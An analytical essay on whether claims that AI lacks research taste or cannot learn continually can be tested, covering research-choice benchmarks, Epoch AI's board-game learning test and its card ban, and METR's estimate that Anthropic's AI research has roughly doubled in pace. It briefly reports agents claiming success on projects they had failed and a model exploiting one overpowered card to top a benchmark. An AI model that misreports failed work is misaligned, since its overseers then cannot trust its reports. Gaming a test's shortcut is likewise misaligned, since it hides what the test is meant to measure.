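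Models also tend to do better when experiments settle the answer than when people's opinions do. Their training may explain this, since it favors tasks that a computer can check. Noise is another possible explanation, because disagreement among graders pushes everyone's score toward chance, however good their taste. Noise probably explains some of the low scores on TASTE, but it doesn't explain why Fable 5 seems to have done worse than guessing on some pairs, or why both graders in the shadow evaluations were so sure of their verdicts. SnyderBench's results on design are an exception to the pattern, since models won there even though opinions alone decided the result.

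Tests of whole projects are hard to compare even with each other. Trehan and Chopra saw agents claim success when they had failed, whereas Kirgis and colleagues saw agents abandon promising ideas after weak experiments and honestly report that nothing had worked. Newer models may just make different mistakes. But if both kinds of mistake show a lack of taste, almost any bad decision would too, and saying that AI lacks taste doesn't predict what it will do wrong next. A much better claim is that agents will drop a good idea after one experiment that was too small to test it, because anyone with the logs can check that.

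### Whether asking for whole projects is a retreat

A skeptic has changed the test if they said that AI couldn't choose good experiments, saw it match experts at that, and then asked for whole projects. Most published skepticism about taste doesn't follow this pattern. Kirgis and colleagues released the shadow evaluations in August 2026, two months before P-Zero reported that AI had passed its expert baseline. Skeptics also have a reason to test AI on whole projects, because they doubt that AI research can be automated, and automating it means doing such projects without help.

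Anthropic, however, gives a reason to think single choices are enough. It describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, so a model that makes these well should eventually be able to run an investigation. But someone who makes the right decision 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting twenty in a row right. Researchers still get through long projects because they notice many of their mistakes and go back, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

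That is odd, given that Anthropic's test measures how well a model finds a better step after a wrong turn. The two studies used different models, but it may matter more that the agent in the shadow evaluations had made the mistake itself and had been building on it for days. In Anthropic's test, the model looked once at someone else's wrong turn.

To tell these explanations apart, one could show a fresh copy of the same model the points where the agents gave up on their best ideas, and have experts judge what it proposes. If the fresh copy does much better, the model has the taste but loses it during long work, and a scaffold that regularly gets a second opinion from a fresh copy might fix that. The agents could already have done something similar by starting helpers with no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely used helpers to start over.

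Asking for whole projects is fair, then, but a rejected paper is weak evidence about taste. Both papers in the shadow evaluations also broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to get them rejected unread. Two of the five main failures that Kirgis and colleagues identify, losing track of time and budget and forgetting instructions, are not really failures of taste. The coauthors disagree about the other three. Some see a lack of creativity or judgment, and others think the agents got stuck on their first conclusions. Success on a whole project, like success on Epoch AI's test of inventing new methods, would nearly be enough to show taste, so an accepted paper would be stronger evidence against the skeptics than a rejected one is for them.

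Skeptics can keep asking for whole projects without moving the goalposts if they accept the result of the narrower tests, which is that the best models now choose experiments about as well as experts do on a fixed problem. Skeptics should also state their remaining objections in advance. For example, people chose the research questions in the shadow evaluations, and anyone who thinks this would make a success unimpressive should say so now, while the agents are still failing.

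### When human graders disagree

Skeptics have their best case on the choice of question, which is also the hardest thing to measure. Hall and Myers found that the human graders in SnyderBench did not consistently agree on the quality of questions. They wonder whether models have yet to learn what makes a question important, or whether the quality of a political science question is not a meaningful concept. They also suggest that people might value a question because a human asked it, but that can't easily explain the preference for Snyder's questions, because the graders didn't know which ones were his.

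Some arithmetic shows what disagreement does to a test. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

TASTE's 77% agreement would mean that *q* is about 87%. A judge who was always right would then score only 87% on the benchmark, and Fable 5's 60% would mean it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which gives a *q* of about 62%. Those pairs were different and mostly harder, so the numbers don't show that Fable 5 is as good as a researcher working alone. But much of the human lead may come from discussing the proposals and leaving out difficult cases.

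When agreement falls to 50%, *q* is also 50%, and the researchers are doing no better than chance. No model can beat chance on such a test, even with perfect taste, so the test can't refute the skeptic's claim. The models' failure doesn't support the claim either, because the claim was that AI lacks an ability that people have, and the test provides no evidence that people have it.

SnyderBench is slightly more complicated, because graders mostly preferred Snyder's questions, and random choices would have produced a tie. That preference is compatible with graders agreeing no more often than chance predicts. If two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, but their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on 58% of pairs by chance. They would share a general preference for Snyder's kind of question without agreeing on which of the questions are good. The preference could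 reflect real quality, or a familiar style that PhD candidates in the field have learned to associate with published work. More pairs would measure the preference more precisely, but wouldn't show where it comes from.

One response to disagreement is to look for cases where people do agree, as Baig and colleagues did for TASTE. Among pairs of proposals written for the same question, agreement after discussion rose from 53% to 68% when they kept only the judgments that researchers were strongly confident about. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised it further. But this filtering removes most of the data, since only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion came with strong confidence. The remaining cases are mostly easy, and a researcher's taste may matter most in the harder ones. Agreement also doesn't prove quality, because ten people from two AI safety programs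 may share the same fashions.

The other way is to wait and see how the chosen research turns out. TastyBench does this with citations, and it would be more informative if experts were given the same prediction task as the models. A more ambitious test in AI research would have researchers and models each choose questions, give all the questions to the same agents to carry out, and check a year later which results other people had built on. This would be slow and still depend partly on luck, but nobody would have to agree in advance on what makes a good question.

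Skeptics may object that a task with a measurable outcome is verifiable and so doesn't test real taste. The objection is fair when a computer can check the outcome within minutes, because developers can train a model on it directly. It is weaker when the outcome takes a year to arrive and depends on what other researchers find useful, because human researchers develop their taste from the same kind of feedback. Someone who rejects both later outcomes and agreement among graders has ruled out every kind of evidence that people have better taste than AI.

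## Can "AI cannot learn continually" be tested?

Research taste is hard to measure because people disagree about what good research is. Continual learning should be easier to measure, since researchers can give a system the same kind of task many times and see whether it improves. But "AI cannot learn continually" can mean two things, and evidence against one may not count against the other.

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the lack of continual learning in LLMs was a "huge huge problem", and that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts how others responded. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on Patel's podcast several months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August that the problem was probably "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher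 at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay other firms to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job, so the companies must expect models to stay bad at learning that way. He accepts that it makes sense to teach a common skill once instead of having every copy of a model learn it, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. The spending is still weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company competing for customers will pay for skills it can sell this year even if it expects models to learn on the job next year.

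### The mechanism and the results

An LLM stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another. Training changes the weights, but the company freezes them when it releases the model, so correcting a chatbot doesn't change them. If the chatbot seems to remember the correction a week later, the software around the model has saved a note and added it to the model's input.

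The claim that AI cannot learn continually can be about mechanism, meaning that a model's weights don't change after release, or about results, meaning that the system doesn't get better with practice.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, list three places where a system can keep what it learns: the context window, a store of notes or files, and the weights. The context window is the text a model is working with, which it loses when the session ends, while a store lasts from one session to the next. Memory features that use either of these are already common, but changing the weights after release is still a research topic. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about testing continual learning, likewise said that the weights "don't really change" once a company has released a model.

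The mechanism claim is therefore true of today's leading models. Longer context windows and better notes can't refute it, because they don't change the weights. But they can refute the results claim if they make the system perform better. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a new kind of memory in its coding tool, Codex. Earlier models compressed a full context window into a summary, which could leave out why a particular fix had failed. Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the old windows. So the claim that Astra can't build on yesterday's failed fix may now be false, even though its weights are still frozen.

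Frozen weights matter for automating AI research only if they limit the research a system can do, and they might. Transformer puts one of the largest context windows at about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, and a researcher's experience over several years may not fit. If it doesn't, the system has to choose what to write down, and people find it hard to write down a skill. A model that has read excellent notes on debugging training runs may still be worse at debugging them than one trained on thousands of examples.

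Frozen weights may also not matter much. Nathan Lambert, as Transformer quotes him, expects that scaling up current systems will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggests that enough varied training could produce agents that handle any new situation by taking notes as they go, and that thousands of copies could gather experience for the next round of training. Even if AI needed 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, the copies together might learn it faster. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. AI research is somewhere in between, because a company can run 1,000 small experiments at once but not 1,000 of its largest training runs.

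Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new versions of a model as continual learning, because a developer has to decide to make them. By that definition, a model that a company retrained every week on the past week's work still wouldn't learn continually, although its users might hardly notice the difference. Skeptics who rely on the mechanism claim should say whether weekly retraining would count.

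### Whether forgetting is the real problem

The usual explanation for freezing the weights is catastrophic forgetting. When developers train a neural network on a new task, it can abruptly get much worse at the old ones. A related problem is loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks.

Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that researchers concentrated on the wrong problems. In several studies, networks that had apparently forgotten a task still carried much of the relevant information in their inner layers. The damage was mostly in the last layers, and retraining those restored the old ability fairly easily. Loss of plasticity isn't universal either. Lampinen still considers people better than AI at continual learning.

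If Lampinen is right, forgetting may not be a fundamental obstacle, so it is weak support for a long forecast. But if a company announced that it had solved forgetting, that would not refute Patel, since a model can remember everything it was taught and still learn slowly from experience.

Google has tested designs that do change some weights during use. One design, Titans, attaches a small memory module that updates itself whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen, according to Transformer. Another, Nested Learning, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Google's Nested Learning model, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method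 was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

Freezing a model's weights protects them from being overwritten, but the system can still get worse at old tasks. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents more and more tools, skills and specialist helpers, then retests them on tasks they could already do. Some do worse simply because they have more options.

### Epoch AI's board game

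In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, a direct test of the results claim. Models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a wilderness exploration game (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). The game is obscure, so models have probably not memorized it. It consists almost entirely of cards, so models that are bad at interpreting images can still play. It also takes a long time to master, and a single playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

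In the original test, models played the game 10 or 30 times. They had the rules, a card database and a map, and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the models could use the rest to experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 of 21 objectives that one experienced player reached.

The models made the same mistakes throughout. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and got 15 rounds a day. Random play averaged 3.5 points and about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points and got 7.7 rounds, so they had about half as long as the expert to pursue their objectives. They also experimented very little. A player can score twice as much with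 the strongest deck as with the weakest, and there are 32 basic types, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. Gemini rushed through four practice playthroughs to get to the ones that counted.

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide written with an experienced player's advice. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggested that better notes wouldn't have helped much. But the models improved more when Epoch AI later replaced the guide with step-by-step instructions. Apparently, the models could use notes that were specific enough but had trouble writing such notes themselves.

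### The audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the original version of the test. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* summarizes the audit, dated July 31, and Epoch AI's replies. The auditors thought the game was an excellent test of game playing, but concluded only that it "may measure continual learning" and that it gave models poor conditions for such learning.

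Models could carry lessons forward only through their own notes and compaction, which automatically summarizes a context window that has become too long. The auditors found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. They suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs. Epoch AI turned down the first two suggestions because it wants to know how well models manage their notes and cope with compaction without help. It had already tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but later stopped because the extra ones cost a lot and made little difference.

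Epoch AI's position is reasonable for a test of models as most people use them. But an AI company trying to automate its research would give its models all the help it could, and details of the setup affected scores a lot. When Epoch AI made compaction happen earlier, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. The July result was therefore good evidence about those models in that setup, but much weaker evidence that AI can't learn from practice.

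The auditors also wanted to see how models did without notes or compaction. Epoch AI considered this impractical because models compact several times in a single playthrough, but it had just introduced a similar comparison, the learning score. This takes the better of a model's last two scores in a run of ten playthroughs and subtracts its better score from a separate run of two, in which the model knows that both playthroughs count. A model that completes 12 objectives in the longer run and 9 in the shorter one has a learning score of 3. Around the time of the audit, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

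### The card ban

That summer Epoch AI also paid 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks to play under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each. Two dropped out early. The others earned a bonus for completing at least 10 objectives, which Epoch AI labeled "better than AI", and another for reaching 15. The best player completed all 21.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI began to see average scores above the human median, and occasionally scores as good as the best player's. According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and planning efficient routes. Earlier models had played the card without discovering how much it could do.

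Epoch AI banned the card on September 22. It called Astra's approach legitimate and acknowledged that its best human player had used the card too. But it wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game, not whether they can find "one weird trick". It also checked several other leading models and found that the ban didn't significantly change their scores.

Epoch AI published a test, then changed the rules after a model did extremely well. This looks like moving the goalposts. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, said Astra had found "a creative way to break" the benchmark (Stewart, 2026), but people often admire researchers for finding unexpected shortcuts.

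But a perfect score doesn't show that a model got better with practice, since Astra could have spotted the card in the database and used it from the beginning. The card could also have hidden learning. A model that scores 21 in both its short and long runs gets a learning score of zero, however well it learns, because it has no room to improve. Banning the card left room for improvement, so the new version was better able to refute the claim Epoch AI made in July.

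The ban was a reasonable correction to a flawed test, and Epoch AI also didn't use it to protect that claim. It reported the high scores and later reported learning gains. It planned to keep testing new models with the card allowed, though it left those results off its public charts. The claim failed even though the test changed, so Epoch AI didn't move the goalposts.

The card ban does have two weaknesses. First, it may have excluded a real case of learning, if Astra worked out how to exploit the card only after several playthroughs. Comparing Astra's short and long runs with the card allowed would show whether this happened. Second, the ban makes the comparison with humans unfair. The human participants played in July and August, when the card was legal, and Epoch AI's charts still compare their average and top scores with those of models that can't use it. A skeptic who cites the remaining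 gap between AI and the best human player is holding AI to a stricter rule.

### What happened to the learning scores

By October, in one of Epoch AI's experimental settings, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models had gained between two and three. The test has 21 objectives, and Epoch AI now usually runs each experiment five times, so a difference of one objective may not mean much. But the gains had previously been roughly zero, and the increase is hard to attribute to an easier test because Epoch AI had rejected most of the auditors' suggestions for helping the models.

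In a later Epoch AI analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 isn't among them, so its gain of five in one setting was perhaps not typical.

Comparing these gains with people's is difficult because a person can't forget the game and start again. Epoch AI instead subtracts a person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the scored ones at the end. The participants knew that the early playthroughs didn't count. If they took them less seriously, their improvement looks bigger than it was, and the gap between people and models is smaller than measured. Epoch AI read the records and didn't see anyone wasting early playthroughs, so the effect is probably small.

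Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games, which Epoch AI suggested in July would help. Such training would mostly raise the scores in both the short and the long run, so it doesn't easily explain why the difference between them grew. It could if it taught models how to learn a game, but then they would have gained the ability Epoch AI wanted to test.

The claim that AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice was true in July but is now false. Anyone who cited it then as evidence that AI can't learn on the job should give the new result similar weight. The result still covers only one game, and ten playthroughs would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, about a week at a job.

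### Getting better at a task and improving one piece of work

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, came out six days after Epoch AI's first results and seemed to contradict them. It reports that agents learn from experience in a very regular way, and that the learning speed of leading models has doubled about every three months. Its tests included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which had shown no learning on Epoch AI's board game.

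EdgeBench has 134 tasks in science and machine learning, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task, and agents get at least 12 hours. An agent can run its own tests any number of times. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which scores the work against hidden criteria and returns feedback.

The researchers averaged the scores over all tasks and fitted the curve

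*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^β)

where *t* is the time spent on the task, *S*max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β is how steep the curve is. If *t*mid is two hours and β is 1, an agent reaches 50% of its ceiling after two hours, 75% after six and 86% after twelve. The real averages fit such curves almost perfectly, and the first six and a half hours were enough to predict the rest of a 12-hour run. Single tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, so the curve can't say how one research project will go.

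On EdgeBench, an agent keeps working on the same program or proof, and *S*(*t*) is its best score so far, which can't go down. Even an agent that learned nothing would tend to improve this score by trying things at random, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the agent has become more skilled. In EBR-bench's board game, every playthrough starts from the beginning and only the lessons carry over.

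In EdgeBench, agents that kept their experience did better than agents that started over several times, which is evidence of more than random trying. But a short *t*mid can mean either that a model learns quickly or that it already knew most of what it needed. A model can also reach its ceiling sooner without having a higher one. The doubling trend covers only models released between September 2025 and July 2026, long enough for about three doublings.

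The kind of learning that matters depends on the claimed bottleneck. An agent that steadily improves one piece of work for days could carry out a research project even if it forgot everything afterward. Patel's claim is about learning across tasks, in which a worker does the next task better because of the last one.

Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa presented in the talk, tests that kind of learning on more practical work. It has tasks in six areas, including epidemiology, sales forecasting and poker. Each system goes through a series of related tasks twice, once keeping its memory and once with its memory reset after every task. The gain is the difference in reward between the two runs. Like Epoch AI's learning score, it separates learning from the ability a model started with.

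In one series, agents answer questions about an unfamiliar database. An agent that learns should need fewer queries as it gets to know the tables. Partway through, the testers change the database, so the agent also has to notice which of its knowledge is out of date.

The simplest method, leaving all the earlier experience in the context window, worked best. It beat more expensive systems that select and organize memories, both on reward and on gain for the money. That supports Lambert's view that ordinary LLMs may achieve a lot without a special mechanism, though Asawa, who favors methods that change the weights, accepts that longer tasks might alter the ranking.

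The failures were often basic. In sales forecasting, a model lowered its forecast after learning that it was too high. After learning that the new forecast was too low, it went back to the original instead of choosing a number in between. In epidemiology, a model with a notepad dismissed its own notes as belonging to a different study, although they applied. A model can have the information and still not benefit from it, so having a memory feature doesn't by itself refute the results claim.

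### Patel's predictions after a year

Patel predicted that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. There has certainly been progress, as the learning scores show, but it is less clear that a company has released anything under that name. OpenAI describes Astra's notes in Codex as a way to keep and recover information when a context window fills up. Whether such memory features count depends on how strictly the prediction's wording is applied, since a strict reading requires a product that a company calls continual learning. A company could make this part of the prediction come true just by choosing a different name, so it isn't a good test of what AI can do.

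Douglas's prediction for the same year has a similar problem, because he didn't say what solving continual learning "in a satisfying way" would require. Leading models haven't done it if it requires weights that keep changing after release, but some have if it means learning a board game from practice almost as well as people do.

Patel's other forecast, of 5 to 10 years to human-level continual learning, is still open. He expects continual learning to develop over time rather than be solved at a single moment. He compares it to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from text in the context window, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and companies are still improving. Rapid progress from a low starting point is consistent with this view. But we would also expect a jump from no measurable learning to nearly human gains within months if 5 to 10 years were too long, so the board game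 results should make Patel's supporters somewhat less confident.

They can reply that ten games give far less experience than a career does, and that notes may stop helping a model long before a person would stop learning. This reply is worth testing because it explains how frozen weights could hold back results. If models leveled off after ten playthroughs while people kept improving, and better notes didn't close the gap, the frozen weights would be a likely cause. Epoch AI's 18-playthrough runs were a step toward such a test. Epoch stopped running them as standard on September 22, before Gemini 4 Neon and Fable 5.2 gave it a reason to test how much further a model can improve.

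## Does faster AI research refute the bottleneck claims?

If AI lacks an ability that research needs, people have to supply it, and the time they take limits how fast research can go. A bottleneck claim can therefore be tested against the speed of research as well as test scores. In one way speed is the better test, because people can check whether a company is improving its models faster than before without agreeing on what good research taste is.

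### Amdahl's law

The formula for this limit goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a program. Suppose a project takes a year without AI, and AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*. That share now takes *p*/*s* of a year, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives the overall speed-up:

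*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a project takes a year and AI does half the work ten times as fast as people did, the project takes 0.55 of a year, so the speed-up is 1.8. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 1.98. It can't exceed 2, because people still need half a year for their half. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the original time taken by the work AI speeds up. For a threefold speed-up, AI has to speed up at least two thirds of the work, or 74% if it is only ten times as fast.

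Skeptics were using Amdahl's law well before the recent evidence on speed came in. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post from 2025, raised it against a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. But the law only gives a prediction if skeptics say how much of the work needs the ability they think AI lacks. Someone who thinks only people can choose questions and interpret results, and that this takes 40% of a researcher's time, should expect research to speed up by a factor of at most 2.5. A threefold speed-up would refute that prediction, but it wouldn't show that AI has taste, because taste might take up less of the work than the skeptic thought.

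The law assumes a fixed list of tasks that people and AI do one after another, but real research is more flexible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in METR's interviews at Anthropic, one researcher recalled that coding up a single idea could take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments. With AI, they try far more ideas. If trying ten ideas partly makes up for not knowing which is best, fast coding can substitute for taste, and the speed-up can exceed the law's ceiling. The law can also overestimate the speed-up, because checking AI's work takes time and wasn't on the original list.

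Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other research work, which his model represents as an elasticity of substitution. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If the elasticity is zero, extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work, and Kwa's formula becomes Amdahl's law. If it is one, the speed-up is the square root of the increase in code, about 2.8 in this case, and it has no upper limit as the amount of code grows.

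Kwa rejects an elasticity of zero, the strict version of the bottleneck. If coding took no time, researchers could spend all their time on the other half of the job and do twice as much of it. They would then need only twice as much code, but code output has risen eightfold. This argument assumes that people write code because it is useful. Kwa admits that AI may use more lines for the same job, that researchers may write things they barely need, and that coding with AI is fun. But for the strict version to hold, at least three quarters of today's code would have to be padding or unnecessary. Kwa's rough estimate is that AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long as it would otherwise be, which implies much less padding than that. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

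### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Code output is only an indirect sign of progress. The best evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

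The main public evidence for faster AI research is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

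It also matters whether progress has sped up lastingly or only jumped once. A single jump could come from one unusually good model, while a steeper trend suggests that the company is working faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. METR said only that those scores make a lasting change more plausible.

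METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and called this judgment very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So AI had not automated the research, even at the company where METR measured the doubling.

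*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding should matter more to skeptics than any other in METR's assessment, but they can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, and METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, so METR's judgment deserves some weight. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have chosen the same ones as METR.

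### How much human work a doubling leaves

Amdahl's law gives the minimum share of the work that AI must speed up to produce a given overall gain. If research speed doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8.

| Speed-up due to AI | Smallest share, if AI takes no time | Smallest share, if AI is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 26% |
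| 1.8 | 44% | 49% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% |

A skeptic who says that half the work has to stay human can therefore just barely accept METR's central estimate. If AI could speed up no more than a third of the work, the overall speedup could not exceed 1.5. A skeptic who thought so is probably wrong, but could still be right if the true speedup is near the low end of METR's range. These numbers are rough, because a company that improves its benchmark scores isn't working through a fixed list of tasks.

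They may also be too favorable to the skeptics, since the pace of progress depends on computing as well as people. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to separate the two. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing for experiments, which Cotra treats as about equally important, so labor has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so she guesses that researchers now need a speed-up of about ten times to sustain the doubled pace.

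A tenfold speed-up here means that AI is as useful as letting researchers do everything, including thinking and meetings, ten times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, uses a similar definition in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought at the time that even a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up leaves at most 10% of researchers' old work at human speed. If Cotra is right, the work that only people can do, including choosing questions and judging results, used to take at most 10% of their time. That would be hard to reconcile with the view that human judgment is a large part of research. But Kwa estimates that doubling the pace of research takes only about a 3.5-fold speed-up, which would leave up to 29% of the work at human speed. The estimates differ because Kwa gives labor slightly more weight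 and doesn't adjust for training compute or for discoveries getting harder.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12. That figure comes from informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, which METR treated as very loose evidence. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

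### METR's pilot experiment

METR ran that experiment by letting developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. It tried to repeat the study with newer tools, but more and more developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit, since the developers who refused may have been the ones AI helped most.

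METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from the end of November, avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model, which means training an already trained model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

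The newer model thus removed about 45% of the human time, which is evidence against the view that only people could do the work left over with Opus 4.6. However, the task was well suited to AI. METR had chosen the problem, and participants could measure success with a clock, so they needed little of the judgment that skeptics have in mind. The pilot also compares two models rather than AI with no AI. Its 1.8 matches the 1.8 attributed to AI at Anthropic only by coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things.

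If METR repeated the experiment on a task where participants had to choose the question, the result would be much more relevant to taste. A large gain on the script and almost none on the open-ended task would support the skeptics.

### Compute as a bottleneck

Better AI doesn't make an experiment finish sooner if the experiment has to wait for computers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an extreme version of this idea, in which progress in algorithms depends only on how advanced they already are and how much computing goes into experiments. The model leaves out research labor, so adding a million AI researchers without adding computers wouldn't speed up progress. The paper calls this assumption plausible, but makes it partly to keep the mathematics simple.

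Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings rule out such strong views. If only computing mattered, more labor could not have doubled the pace while computing grew no faster than before.

This depends on what Anthropic did with its computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments. Training compute, which METR ruled out as the cause, is a different part of the budget. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

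research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labor and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI's share, 44%. In the additive terms used for the table, AI alone would then have sped up research by a factor of about 1.4, which would require at least 31% of the work to have become faster.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives and has no data on it. If Anthropic did add it, Davidson's argument is weaker, because labor and experiment compute would have risen together, and even the compute-only model could explain some of the speed-up. But this doesn't seem to make AI less important to the outcome, since on Tadepalli's account the company added computing because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test.

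Davidson still thinks that compute limits could "bite" later, and considers this the most plausible form of the bottleneck view. Two formulas show how that could happen. In Greenblatt's formula, more labor always helps, even if compute stays on its old path. The second formula uses the same weights but follows the form of Amdahl's law, 1/(0.55/labor + 0.45), so its result can't exceed about 2.2 however much labor is added.

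| Increase in research labor | Research speed without a ceiling | Research speed with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |

With four times the labor, both formulas give results well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so a doubling doesn't show which is closer to the truth. With a hundred times the labor, their results are very different. A skeptic who relies on compute limits can accept the doubling without changing the argument, but should say roughly where the ceiling is.

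### What people expect next

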